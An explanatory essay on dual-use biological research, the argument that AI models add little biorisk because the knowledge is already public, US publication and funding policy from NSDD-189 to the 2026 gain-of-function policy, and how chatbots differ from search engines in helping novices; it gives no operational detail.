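# The public availability of dual-use biological information and the added risk from AI

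## Dual-use biology and the argument from public availability

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that others could use to cause harm. Much of biology is dual-use, because stopping an infection requires learning what makes it succeed. Scientists publish most of this work, and anyone with a web browser can read much of it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from similar text and can restate it on request. Since 2023, there has been a dispute in AI policy over how much danger a model adds by doing this. Some analysts and government advisers have made the argument from public availability, which is that a model adds very little danger because the knowledge is already public.

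### The terms

Suppose an engineer finds a weak point in a popular bicycle lock and publishes the result so that the maker can fix it. The article helps cyclists but might also help thieves, which makes the work *dual-use research*. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines the term similarly for the life sciences, as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results can serve benevolent or harmful ends.

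*Dual-use research of concern* (DURC) is a narrower class of life-science research that US policy singled out for special oversight. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied the label to work whose results could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. The 2024 wording is a little looser and includes results that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". If the subject were locks, a general study of metal fatigue would fall outside the class and a printable template for a master key would fall inside it. The category became obsolete in US policy when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies. The new policy focuses on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous.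 The term DURC is still common in writing on AI and biology, much of which predates the change.

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The lock article is an example, because it would help thieves only if it were accurate. In its 2026 policy, the U.S. government listed information hazards among the harms that research can cause.

The *baseline* is the set of resources a person would have without the AI model under assessment. For the would-be thief, it includes the article, a search engine and perhaps a relative in the trade. *Marginal risk* is the risk with the model minus the risk at the baseline. If thieves in a town take 1,000 bicycles a year before a chatbot arrives and 1,010 a year afterwards, and the chatbot is the only cause of the increase, the marginal risk is ten thefts a year, regardless of how many questions about locks the chatbot has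 answered.

*Uplift* is the measured improvement in a person's performance when AI is added to the baseline. If volunteers with the internet open 40 out of 100 bicycle locks, and volunteers with the internet and a chatbot open 46, the uplift is six locks per hundred. An experimenter can measure uplift like this in an afternoon. Marginal risk is harder to measure because it also depends on how many people want to steal bicycles and what other obstacles they face.

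Last, *tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. For example, a locksmith learns to feel a pin settle into place, and someone else can't acquire that skill by reading a description of the feeling.

### Why biology is hard to sort

No clear line separates the dangerous part of biology from the rest, so journals can't simply leave it out and AI companies can't simply train their models without it. US officials have been trying to draw that line for more than a decade. In 2012 the government limited its review to fifteen agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, including easier transmission and resistance to treatment. Medical researchers routinely study those same effects. Doctors need to understand how microbes become resistant to a drug to judge whether it will still work next year. Epidemiologists need to know how a disease spreads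 between people to give sensible advice on masks or ventilation. An attacker would want to know the same things and could learn them from the same papers.

One of the seven categories covered experiments that disrupt immunity "without clinical or agricultural justification". The same experiment could therefore fall under the heading in one laboratory and not in another, depending on the reason for doing it. A funding agency can apply this test by asking applicants why they want the money, but the test is useless for sorting the literature, because readers can use a published result for their own purposes, whatever the reason for the experiment was.

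Later policies have not removed the problem. The U.S. government acknowledged in 2024 that the research it was placing under oversight can also support new diagnostics, preventive measures and treatments. It also noted that life-science research produces unexpected results, so a project may need to be reassessed while it is under way. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the 2026 policy moved away from a limited list of pathogens towards an approach centred on the consequences of research. Officials now have to weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and similar defences) against the harm it might do. This may well be a sensible way to assess whole projects, but it provides no rule for classifying individual facts as safe or dangerous. Chatbots provide individual facts, and they can receive the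 same question from a medical student and an attacker.

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument from public availability goes like this:

1. Much of the knowledge that could help someone create a biological threat is dual-use.
2. Scientists normally publish dual-use research.
3. So the knowledge is available without AI.
4. A model that repeats available knowledge changes little.
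5. So the model's marginal risk is small.

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly well supported. Step 1 is supported by the difficulty of separating harmful from beneficial biology. Step 2 fits US policy, which has long treated openness as the rule even for worrying research. Under the 2012 policy, officials were to consider requesting voluntary redaction or classifying the work only if other measures could not contain the risk. In 2024 the government still called free and open communication "vital to a robust scientific enterprise". Step 3 then follows for much of the knowledge, but not all, because some details remain unpublished and tacit knowledge is not written down.

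Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Tax law is entirely public, yet people still pay accountants, partly because they could not find the few clauses that apply to them or would misread them if they did. They also pay for help that no statute contains, since an accountant looks at this year's receipts, spots the entry that will cause trouble and explains what to do about it. Accountants therefore make a difference even though the law is online.

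Step 4 follows from step 3 only if two assumptions hold. The first, *usability*, is that the person in question can in practice find, understand and combine whatever information is available, and tell the good from the bad. The second, *information only*, is that the model provides only facts, so it never diagnoses a failed attempt or adapts an answer to the user's situation.

The usability assumption matters because a model that only restates published information can still add to what a person knows. It adds whatever its answers contain that the person would not find and use correctly at the baseline, and this can be a lot or a little even when all of it is in print. A professor of virology may already be able to find and use nearly everything relevant, in which case the model adds next to nothing. A novice, meaning a person with little or no laboratory training, may be able to find and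 use only a small part of it. The argument is therefore strongest for experts and weakest for novices, which is a problem for it because much of the worry about chatbots has been about novices.

The information-only assumption has problems too. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center describe the most immediate misuse risk as "barrier reduction", in which models and open-source biological tools help people search the literature, reason about procedures and troubleshoot. Help with searching makes existing information easier to use, but help with reasoning and troubleshooting goes beyond supplying facts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that several participants in a roundtable of technical and policy experts similarly said general-purpose models can lower barriers in both knowledge and problem-solving for a wider range of users.

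None of this proves that a model is dangerous. A novice who had all of *P* explained in plain language might still make no progress in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological materials. But that is a separate argument about skill and equipment, and it would be just as strong if none of the knowledge were public. Writers on this subject often conflate it with the argument from public availability.

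### Early statements, 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, at first treated its models' ability to provide information as a risk even when that information was already public. Its document on the risks of GPT-4, released in spring 2023, listed the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key risk (quoted in Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues 2024). On this view, the danger was that the model could save people time and put scattered material from *P* into terms that a non-expert could follow.

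By January 2024 the emphasis had changed. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short briefing for policymakers by staff at the congressionally mandated National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), sets out the argument almost in full. It states that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon" because they offer nothing "beyond what is already available on the internet". It adds that laboratory work takes extensive hands-on training, which a model cannot give. The conclusion depends mostly on this point about skill, which the briefing uses to support the argument about availability. The briefing also undercuts the information-only assumption, since its table of benefits includes tips for troubleshooting experiments, at least for experts. For amateurs it describes a different risk, that a model might wrongly persuade them that they know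 everything they need. It concedes that few empirical studies had measured the risk, and it does not necessarily represent the Commission's official position.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024) reported an experiment that found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. The company's researchers also concluded that biorisk information is "relatively easily accessible, even without AI", and that online sources held more dangerous content than they had realised. The remark about accessibility has been widely repeated, usually without its context. It rests in part on an informal look at what participants had searched for, and every participant had taken at least one university course in biology, with half holding doctorates. It is therefore decent evidence of what trained people can find, but much weaker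 evidence of what others can.

The argument soon entered the debate on regulation. In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, which cited the Commission, OpenAI and a study from the research organisation RAND, and warned of the risks of regulating too early. It argued that treating chatbots as the "sole gatekeepers of information" overstates the existing barrier to that information.

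In September, Lentzos and colleagues acknowledged in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that chatbots may make dual-use knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but argued that people who are better than average at searching can already find most of it, and perhaps all of it, without a chatbot. The search requirement matters because many people don't meet it. A tool that brings them up to that level expands what they can find, even if it never produces a new fact.

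*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review published in December 2024 by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, is the most careful of the early statements. It relies on studies that compared language models with the internet, rather than inferring a small risk from the fact that the information is public. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found only a handful of such studies and concluded that access to information through the models of the day "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack relative to the internet alone. They also noted that no empirical study had traced the link from better information to the later, physical stages of an attack, so the size of that link is unknown. They warned that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk. The conference version, presented in June 2025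 (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the conclusion on information access.

These statements are less independent than they appear. The Commission's staff cited RAND, and the think tank cited RAND, OpenAI and the Commission. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the RAND and OpenAI studies, then quoted the Commission as agreeing with their own finding. The apparent consensus rested on a very small number of experiments on models that are now several generations old.

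OpenAI's researchers also reasoned that if the information is easy to find and bioterrorism has still been rare, something else is probably holding attackers back. They suggested that attackers may lack access to a wet lab or expertise in fields such as microbiology and virology. Lentzos and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of weapons programmes. They argue that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple, and that skill in handling pathogens has been a higher barrier than obtaining materials.

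This is plausible, but such attacks may be rare for other reasons. Very few people may want to carry one out, and some of those who do may be unable to use what is public, in which case a lack of usable information was part of the obstacle. If expertise is the bottleneck, it consists partly in knowing why something failed and what to try next, and a model that could advise on that would help ease the bottleneck. OpenAI did acknowledge that the situation could change, for instance if cloud labs, which carry out experiments for remote customers, became more common.

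Developers have since become more cautious in their assessments. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that OpenAI had reversed its earlier judgement by April 2025. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that later assessments found models to be on the verge of giving novices meaningful help.

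## How research with harmful uses becomes public

Scientists normally publish dual-use research, which is step 2 of the argument from public availability. The main reason is that few of the people involved have both the power to stop publication and a motive to do so. A finding starts with a grant and an experiment, then goes to a journal or a preprint server (a website where scientists post papers before peer review), and from there into databases, review articles and textbooks. Somebody could hold it back at each point, but in the United States they seldom do.

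### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union was getting militarily useful technology from American universities, and some of them wanted to limit what academics could publish. President Reagan set the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. Agencies may not restrict how federally funded scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

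The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". This is a little circular, since it in effect lets scientists publish research because they usually publish research like it. The definition also doesn't depend on content, so a paper on a dangerous pathogen qualifies as easily as any other paper if it comes from the sort of laboratory that normally publishes.

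Classification is poorly suited to university biology. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify a project before it awards the grant, when nobody knows the results. It can reconsider later, but by then students, technicians and collaborators abroad may know the results, and most of them have no security clearance. The government can therefore classify a paper or leave it unrestricted, but otherwise it can do little except ask the authors to limit what they publish voluntarily. The Bush administration reconsidered the policy in November 2001, weeks after someone had mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, and reaffirmed the directive.

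### The grant and the experiment

A funder can prevent a finding by declining to fund the experiment. For a long time, US funders had no special procedure for doing this with dual-use biology. Peer reviewers scored proposals on scientific merit, and a proposal to learn how a pathogen evades the immune system can score highly.

In 2004 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Biologists call it the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee. The report recommended that scientists oversee worrying research. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and proposed that universities' existing biosafety committees review such experiments before they began. Journal editors would review the results before publication, and a new national board would advise everyone involved. The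 government set up that board as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who wants stricter rules, observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories in the July 2026 policy had already appeared in the Fink report.

The case for relying on scientists is that only a specialist is likely to notice that a dull-looking result would remove an obstacle for an attacker. US officials were still reasoning this way ten years later, when they justified oversight by universities in the Federal Register (2014) by saying that institutions are "most familiar with the life sciences research conducted in their facilities".

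The people who know the most about an experiment also have the most to lose if it stops. A laboratory head who reports a worrying result may delay a student's thesis and put the next grant at risk, while the benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it. Colleagues on a university committee face a milder version of the same problem. All of this can happen in good faith. A scientist who has spent ten years on a disease sees its victims every week and may never have met anyone who would want to spread it, and so naturally tends to judge the benefit large and the danger remote.

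Another difficulty is that reviewers can only guess what an experiment will show before it is done. Once it is done, the researchers may be the only people who know the results, sometimes for months, until they write them up.

### Journals

An editor is often the first person outside the project to see the whole result, and can refuse to publish it. In February 2003, a group of journal editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, accepted in a joint statement that publishing a paper might sometimes do more harm than good. They said that an editor who concluded this about a paper should have it changed or not publish it.

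The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a major publisher in the field, had by then begun screening submissions about select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law controls most tightly. In 2002, its journals received nearly 14,000 manuscripts. Roughly 300 concerned select agents and received closer scrutiny, and the editors sent two of those for further review. Even if the journals had rejected both, screening would have stopped only about one submission in 7,000.

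It is unclear how reassuring these figures are. Microbiologists may rarely write anything that would help an attacker. But the editors chose papers for special screening by the agent involved, so a troubling paper about another organism would not have received it. Authors may also have removed details before submitting, which would make screening look less effective than it was. The figures are also more than twenty years old and come from a single publisher, which took the problem seriously enough to collect them.

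Editors have reasons to publish a paper with possible harmful uses. Scientists need to be able to repeat each other's experiments, and a paper without its methods is hard to check. Rejecting the paper may also achieve nothing, because its authors can submit it elsewhere. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting framework that journals piloted between 2017 and 2019 to strengthen the review process. Authors had to disclose any dual-use oversight in a free-text box. The form had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risk, and it put the whole burden on authors at the very end of the project.

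### Preprints and the bioRxiv study

Authors can also avoid journal review by posting a preprint. Staff at bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screen submissions before posting them, but Sharma and colleagues argue that this screening favours speed over the deeper risk assessment a formal journal might do. They also think the dual-use policies of journals and preprint servers, including bioRxiv, are outdated, with no meaningful update since generative AI arrived.

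In their own study, which they released in May 2026 and describe as ongoing, they try to measure how much dual-use material preprints contain. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and put them through two stages. The first, a keyword filter, kept the 4.5 per cent of preprints that mentioned a term from a list of agents, technical protocols and policy phrases. The team drew the list from the 2024 US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls.

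In the second stage, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these preprints from 0 to 5 on seventeen criteria. Nine concerned DURC, three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (a second category in the 2024 US policy), and five were "governance" criteria that the team devised for the study. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged a preprint if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

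| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected | 52,713 |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 2,361 |
| Scored by the language model | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |

Of the 232 preprints, the model flagged 114 on the DURC criteria, 142 on the pandemic-potential criteria and 53 on the governance criteria. It flagged some on more than one set of criteria.

The 23 per cent flagged is a share of preprints that had already matched a list of worrying words, not of the whole collection. If the same rate held for all 2,361 preprints that matched, about 550 would be flagged, or roughly 1 per cent of the collection. This estimate is rough because the most recent thousand may differ from the rest, and because a keyword filter misses papers that express the same idea in other words.

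The scores are not very reliable. Sharma and colleagues also ran the model on random preprints that the filter had rejected, and on others from a server that carries little biology. Both groups scored close to zero, so the model could at least tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But when the team gave the preprints that had passed the filter to a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average score across all criteria fell from 1.16 to 0.19. The second model would presumably have flagged far fewer papers. GPT-4.1's scores also varied across the three runs. The team measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. None of the seventeen criteria reached 0.80, the usual minimum for a reliable conclusion, though eight passed 0.67, the minimum for exploratory work. Human experts have not checked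 the results on any large scale.

The study also has a limit that better scoring would not fix. It states that it "does not measure operational capability", meaning whether anyone could do something harmful with what they read. The model did not see methods sections, supplementary files or computer code, which normally contain the practical detail. It may therefore have flagged papers that contain nothing useful for causing harm and missed others that contain a good deal. The study does support step 2. Research that touches on regulated concerns is on an open website, and a simple filter plus a commercial language model can pick it out.

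### Databases, reviews and textbooks

Funding rules also make published research more widely available. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest US funder of biomedical research. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, if a journal accepts a manuscript from NIH-funded work on or after 1 July 2025, the authors must submit it to PubMed Central, a free online archive. The archive makes it public on the official date of publication. Previously, authors could keep it behind a paywall for up to a year. Since 1 October 2026, grant holders covered by NIH's data management and sharing policy have also had to report their progress on sharing data in their regular project reports.

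These requirements exist for good reasons. Taxpayers paid for the work, other scientists need the data to check it, and in an outbreak a laboratory that shares a genome may help another design a diagnostic test within days. But the requirements also make sharing the default, so a scientist who wants to withhold a dataset has to ask for an exception and explain why.

Genetic data from human volunteers is often kept in controlled-access repositories to protect the volunteers' privacy. Researchers must apply for access and state their purpose, and NIH proposed in December 2025 to revise and extend the rules on such data. Pathogen genomes, by contrast, usually go into databases that anyone can search. Some researchers have proposed using existing tiered-access systems for the biological data that developers use to train AI.

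Review articles and textbooks come last, and almost nobody considers stopping them. A review gathers results from perhaps two hundred papers, leaves out the ones that did not hold up and explains how the rest fit together. This selection and explanation add to what the papers had already made public. An editor who questioned publishing the review would be told that every fact in it is already in print, which is the argument from public availability on a small scale and overlooks what the review adds. Oversight policies apply to experiments, and nobody does an experiment to write a review. Textbook authors then condense the reviews for students, and by that stage the knowledge has no identifiable owner who could withdraw it.

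### Two attempts to withhold

Scientists and officials have occasionally tried to keep part of a finding out of print. Two cases from the early 2010s ended differently.

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. NIH had paid for both projects. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

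The advice was not binding. The journals were willing to consider it if the government created a way to send the missing details to scientists and health officials with a real need for them, but no such system was ready. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better. At the end of March, NSABB read revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

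The revisions had clarified the findings, and the board had heard more about their value for monitoring flu in birds. Redaction also had a practical drawback. Export rules generally exempt research that scientists publish openly, but a redacted paper might lose this exemption, and emailing the full version to a health ministry abroad could then require a licence. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, and then granted it.

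In the second case, scientists at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. Scientists normally deposit a new gene sequence in a public database when they publish. When this group reported the toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013, they consulted federal agencies and, with the journal's agreement, withheld the sequence until a treatment was available.

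In the botulinum case, the withheld sequence was easier to separate from the rest of the paper. A doctor could learn that an unusual toxin existed and look out for it without seeing the sequence. In the H5N1 papers, the sensitive details were a large part of the evidence. If the journals had removed them, other virologists would have had to take the claims on trust, and teams monitoring wild birds for dangerous changes in the virus would not have known which changes to look for. These teams worked in many countries, so many people would have been entitled to the full version, and the details would have been hard to keep secret. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta before the board gave its advice.

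The researchers' consent probably mattered even more. The California researchers wanted to withhold the sequence and could say when they would release it, whereas the flu researchers thought redaction was a mistake and couldn't say when it would end, since nobody knew when their findings would become harmless. If the flu researchers and the journals had refused the board's advice, the US government could only have turned to classification, which NSDD-189 treats as the exception. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed, but withholding succeeded only in the case where the researchers wanted it.

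Withholding the sequence also prevented other laboratories from examining it. When researchers elsewhere eventually studied the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence became public within about two years. The caution was reasonable given the evidence in 2013, but it delayed the research that showed it was unnecessary.

### The move towards controlling funding

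After the H5N1 dispute, US policy focused on which experiments the government would fund. The first general policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) came out on 29 March 2012, while the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was reconsidering the two H5N1 papers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) noted that if milder measures failed to contain a risk, the government could classify the work or end the project's funding.

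In February 2013 the government followed with new conditions on grants for research on H5N1 and fourteen other agents. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes these as a direct response to the controversy. Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped the disputed work, and *Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) reports that they had resumed it only that January. In December 2017 the health department issued another set of rules, explaining how it would decide whether to fund similar experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, said these rules ended one stage of the debate after six years, though perhaps not the debate itself.

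The 2024 policy was meant to replace this accumulation with a single system. NIH (2025) gave notice that it would apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, which called for a new policy and a halt to federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH rescinded its notice, and in June it told researchers how it would terminate or suspend projects (*Implementation Update*, 2025). Congress was also considering changes to research funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, lists a Senate bill from February 2025 that would deny federal research grants to institutions doing certain gain-of-function work, and two bills from March that would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research.

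### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026 and announced by NIH on 28 July, ends U.S. federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban applies only to projects that involve a biological agent and could cause serious harm to society. The project must also seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily.

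Besides the ban, the policy has a second category for "potential" cases, where one of the outcomes is possible but the risk may be less than substantial. These projects can still get funding if an independent federal review body finds that they do not meet the definition of dangerous research. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the distinction is important because it determines whether a project is reviewed or prohibited. A case counts as "potential" if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but the policy gives no comparable test for a substantial risk.

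A laboratory or university that breaks the policy's rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

The policy is much less strict about purely computational research. The government will still fund scientists who build biological models and software, or who use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves one of those countries or entities. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights the contrast. The White House's science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI for biology, and the policy does not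 prohibit funding the research.

The policy restricts physical experiments but mostly leaves alone research that consists entirely of information, such as computer designs. There is a case for this limit, because a computer design cannot infect anyone, most such designs will presumably never work, and computational biology is central to developing new medicines. But it means that a scientist who produces a design under a federal grant can publish it like any other result.

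Microbiologists have objected mainly to the ban on experiments. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that stopping this work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. ASM has an interest, since it represents the people who would lose the grants, but some researchers who want tighter control are uneasy too. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest of a report in *Science*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says that the possible results range "from too permissive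 to too restrictive".

The projects already on hold give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis. Critics note that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Supporters see the definition's breadth as a strength. Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of uncertain projects because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since a broad definition might satisfy many of them if the review body were quick and sensible. Slow reviews would bring the policy close to the ban that ASM fears.

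### What the policy leaves in print

A funding rule affects only future findings, so a paper from 2012 stays online, along with every review that cites it. The rule also does not stop a laboratory from doing similar work with private or foreign money and publishing the result. The government acknowledges part of this gap and has asked officials to explore controls on privately funded research, but says it would need new legislation to stop all such work by US organisations.

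The policy's provisions on publication are much weaker than those on funding. The government suggests that journals "should consider" review procedures for potential gain-of-function papers and that editors could give such manuscripts stricter scrutiny than usual. If a journal advises authors to identify sensitive details in a cover letter, the authors must describe the precautions they took. A project's risk plan may also require the researchers to alert a publisher before they submit. These last two provisions can bind scientists because they are attached to a grant, which gives the government a limited say over publication. Universities must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but they judge what qualifies. The policy doesn't give any official the power to order a journal to withdraw an unclassified paper.

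The government banned such experiments as too dangerous only after decades of open publication, and an AI model trained on the literature up to 2026 could have learned from all of it. The ban therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is now out of reach. Officials left the old papers online, but that doesn't show that they thought them harmless, since under NSDD-189 they had little power to do anything else.

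Even the funding controls were apparently not yet fully working in mid-November 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. It gave two different deadlines for guidance, 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. The suspension continues, and the projects NIH has flagged stay paused, until the guidance and the review body both exist.

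The latest entry in Harvard Medical School's list is an NIH notice from 16 November, the day before that deadline. The school still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and told researchers to keep monitoring agency guidance. One university's list cannot prove that NIH had issued nothing by then, or show whether the detailed rules were in place by December. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

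## What "accessible" means and what a language model adds

Old papers stay online whatever governments decide about new experiments, so the two sides of this dispute mostly agree that the information exists. They disagree about whether a particular person could use it. People use "accessible" to mean either that the information is available or that a person could use it, and an argument can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

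### Seven steps from a manual to a repair

Suppose a woman wants to fix her old car herself because it stalls whenever the engine gets hot. The maker's repair manual is free online, along with thousands of posts by owners of the same car. Using this information to fix the engine takes seven steps, and a search engine and a chatbot help with them differently.

| Step | With a search engine | With a language model |
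|---|---|---|
| The information exists in public | The manual and the posts are online | No difference |
| She knows to look for it | She has to think of the right query | She describes the stalling, and the answer may mention a sensor she has never heard of |
| She finds it | Quick, if she has the name of the part | Quick, even without the name |
| She understands it | Beginners' guides and videos | An explanation at her level, and answers to her follow-up questions |
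| She tells sound advice from false | Several sources to compare, often with dates and objections | One fluent answer, which may be wrong |
| She combines scattered pieces | She does this herself | The answer comes already combined, though not always correctly |
| She adapts when the repair fails | Old posts about similar failures | A new suggestion within seconds, based on what she reports |

Showing that the repair is "public knowledge" establishes only the first row. Comparisons between chatbots and search engines usually concern finding information, where the difference is fairly small. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on the tools of autumn 2023, Batalis thought it unclear whether chatbots had any advantage over an internet search for existing material. But she noted that chatbot users don't need to know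 the scientific terms.

Knowing what to look for is harder, because the owner won't search for a part she has never heard of. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) writes that one difference between language models and search engines is that a model can raise a variable the user did not know to ask about. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because people online can do this too. If the owner describes the fault on a forum, a stranger may mention the sensor the same day. Someone planning a crime can't ask strangers so freely and may prefer a chatbot, although AI companies monitor conversations too.

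A model may be either better or worse than a search engine at helping people tell sound advice from false. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by the company that makes the Claude chatbot, says the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and suggests that a sufficiently advanced model could guide people to the reliable part. But Joe Torres, who helped run a laboratory trial with novices, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Other users tend to post corrections under a bad forum post, whereas a chatbot's bad answers look much like its good ones. The car owner can ask the chatbot for sources and check them, but if she is good at checking, she had less need of the chatbot in the first place.

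A model probably saves a beginner the most work by combining information. Batalis writes that without a chatbot, a user has to find the information, choose between sources and turn the pieces into a plan. A model does all of this in one reply, but she warns that chatbots may join steps that were never meant to go together or leave out safety precautions.

The largest difference in kind between a manual and a chatbot is that a chatbot can respond when something fails. It can help a car owner with a repair that went wrong this morning, but only using what she notices and reports. If she can't hear that the engine is misfiring, she won't mention it. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further, claiming that models can substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades of experience. That may be true of advice an expert could have written down but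 never did, though it is less plausible for skills that depend on the user's own hands and eyes.

Failure at any of these steps can leave the owner without a working car, so a chatbot makes a difference only if it helps at the steps where she would otherwise have stopped. A clearer explanation of the manual doesn't help if she already understood it. If she would have failed at three steps and the chatbot gets her through two, she has learned something, but the car still doesn't work.

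Users can also fail to get help that a model is able to give. Novices who took a test of virology troubleshooting with the help of language models scored well below models that took it alone, according to the Hindustan Times. An answer that a model could produce is therefore "accessible" only in the weak sense that a published paper is. People who worry about AI can overlook this, just as sceptics can overlook how hard it is to use a library.

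### Novices and experts

A professional mechanic with the same car would work through most of the table without help. She might ask a chatbot for a measurement to save a walk to the office, but she would have fixed the car anyway.

Batalis makes a similar distinction in biology between *scientifically naive* users, who have little or no scientific knowledge or hands-on laboratory experience, and *scientifically knowledgeable* users, who understand the concepts and research techniques. A chatbot may make gathering information easier or faster for naive users, who are more likely to attempt something already known than something new. Knowledgeable users do not need jargon translated. They may use a chatbot to find specialised papers or speed up routine tasks, but in her view this "does not fundamentally change this user's core capabilities".

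She also argues that the barrier to scientific information is low even for beginners. American high-school students learn the basics of genetic engineering in advanced biology classes, more than 75,000 people have taken part in an international student competition in synthetic biology, and anyone else can watch free videos. This is good evidence that a motivated beginner can find and understand elementary biology without AI. It is weaker evidence about the other steps, because students follow a syllabus written by somebody who knew what they should learn, in what order, and which sources to trust. A person working alone towards a goal that no course covers has to decide these things without the knowledge to do it well, and a chatbot might help with those decisions.

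Chatbots could also increase the risk without helping anyone make a weapon. If people believe that a chatbot makes a weapon achievable, some who had assumed it was beyond them may try. Sandbrink makes the same point and adds that more attempts mean a greater chance that one succeeds. Comparing what people can do with and without a chatbot would miss this effect because it doesn't measure how many people try.

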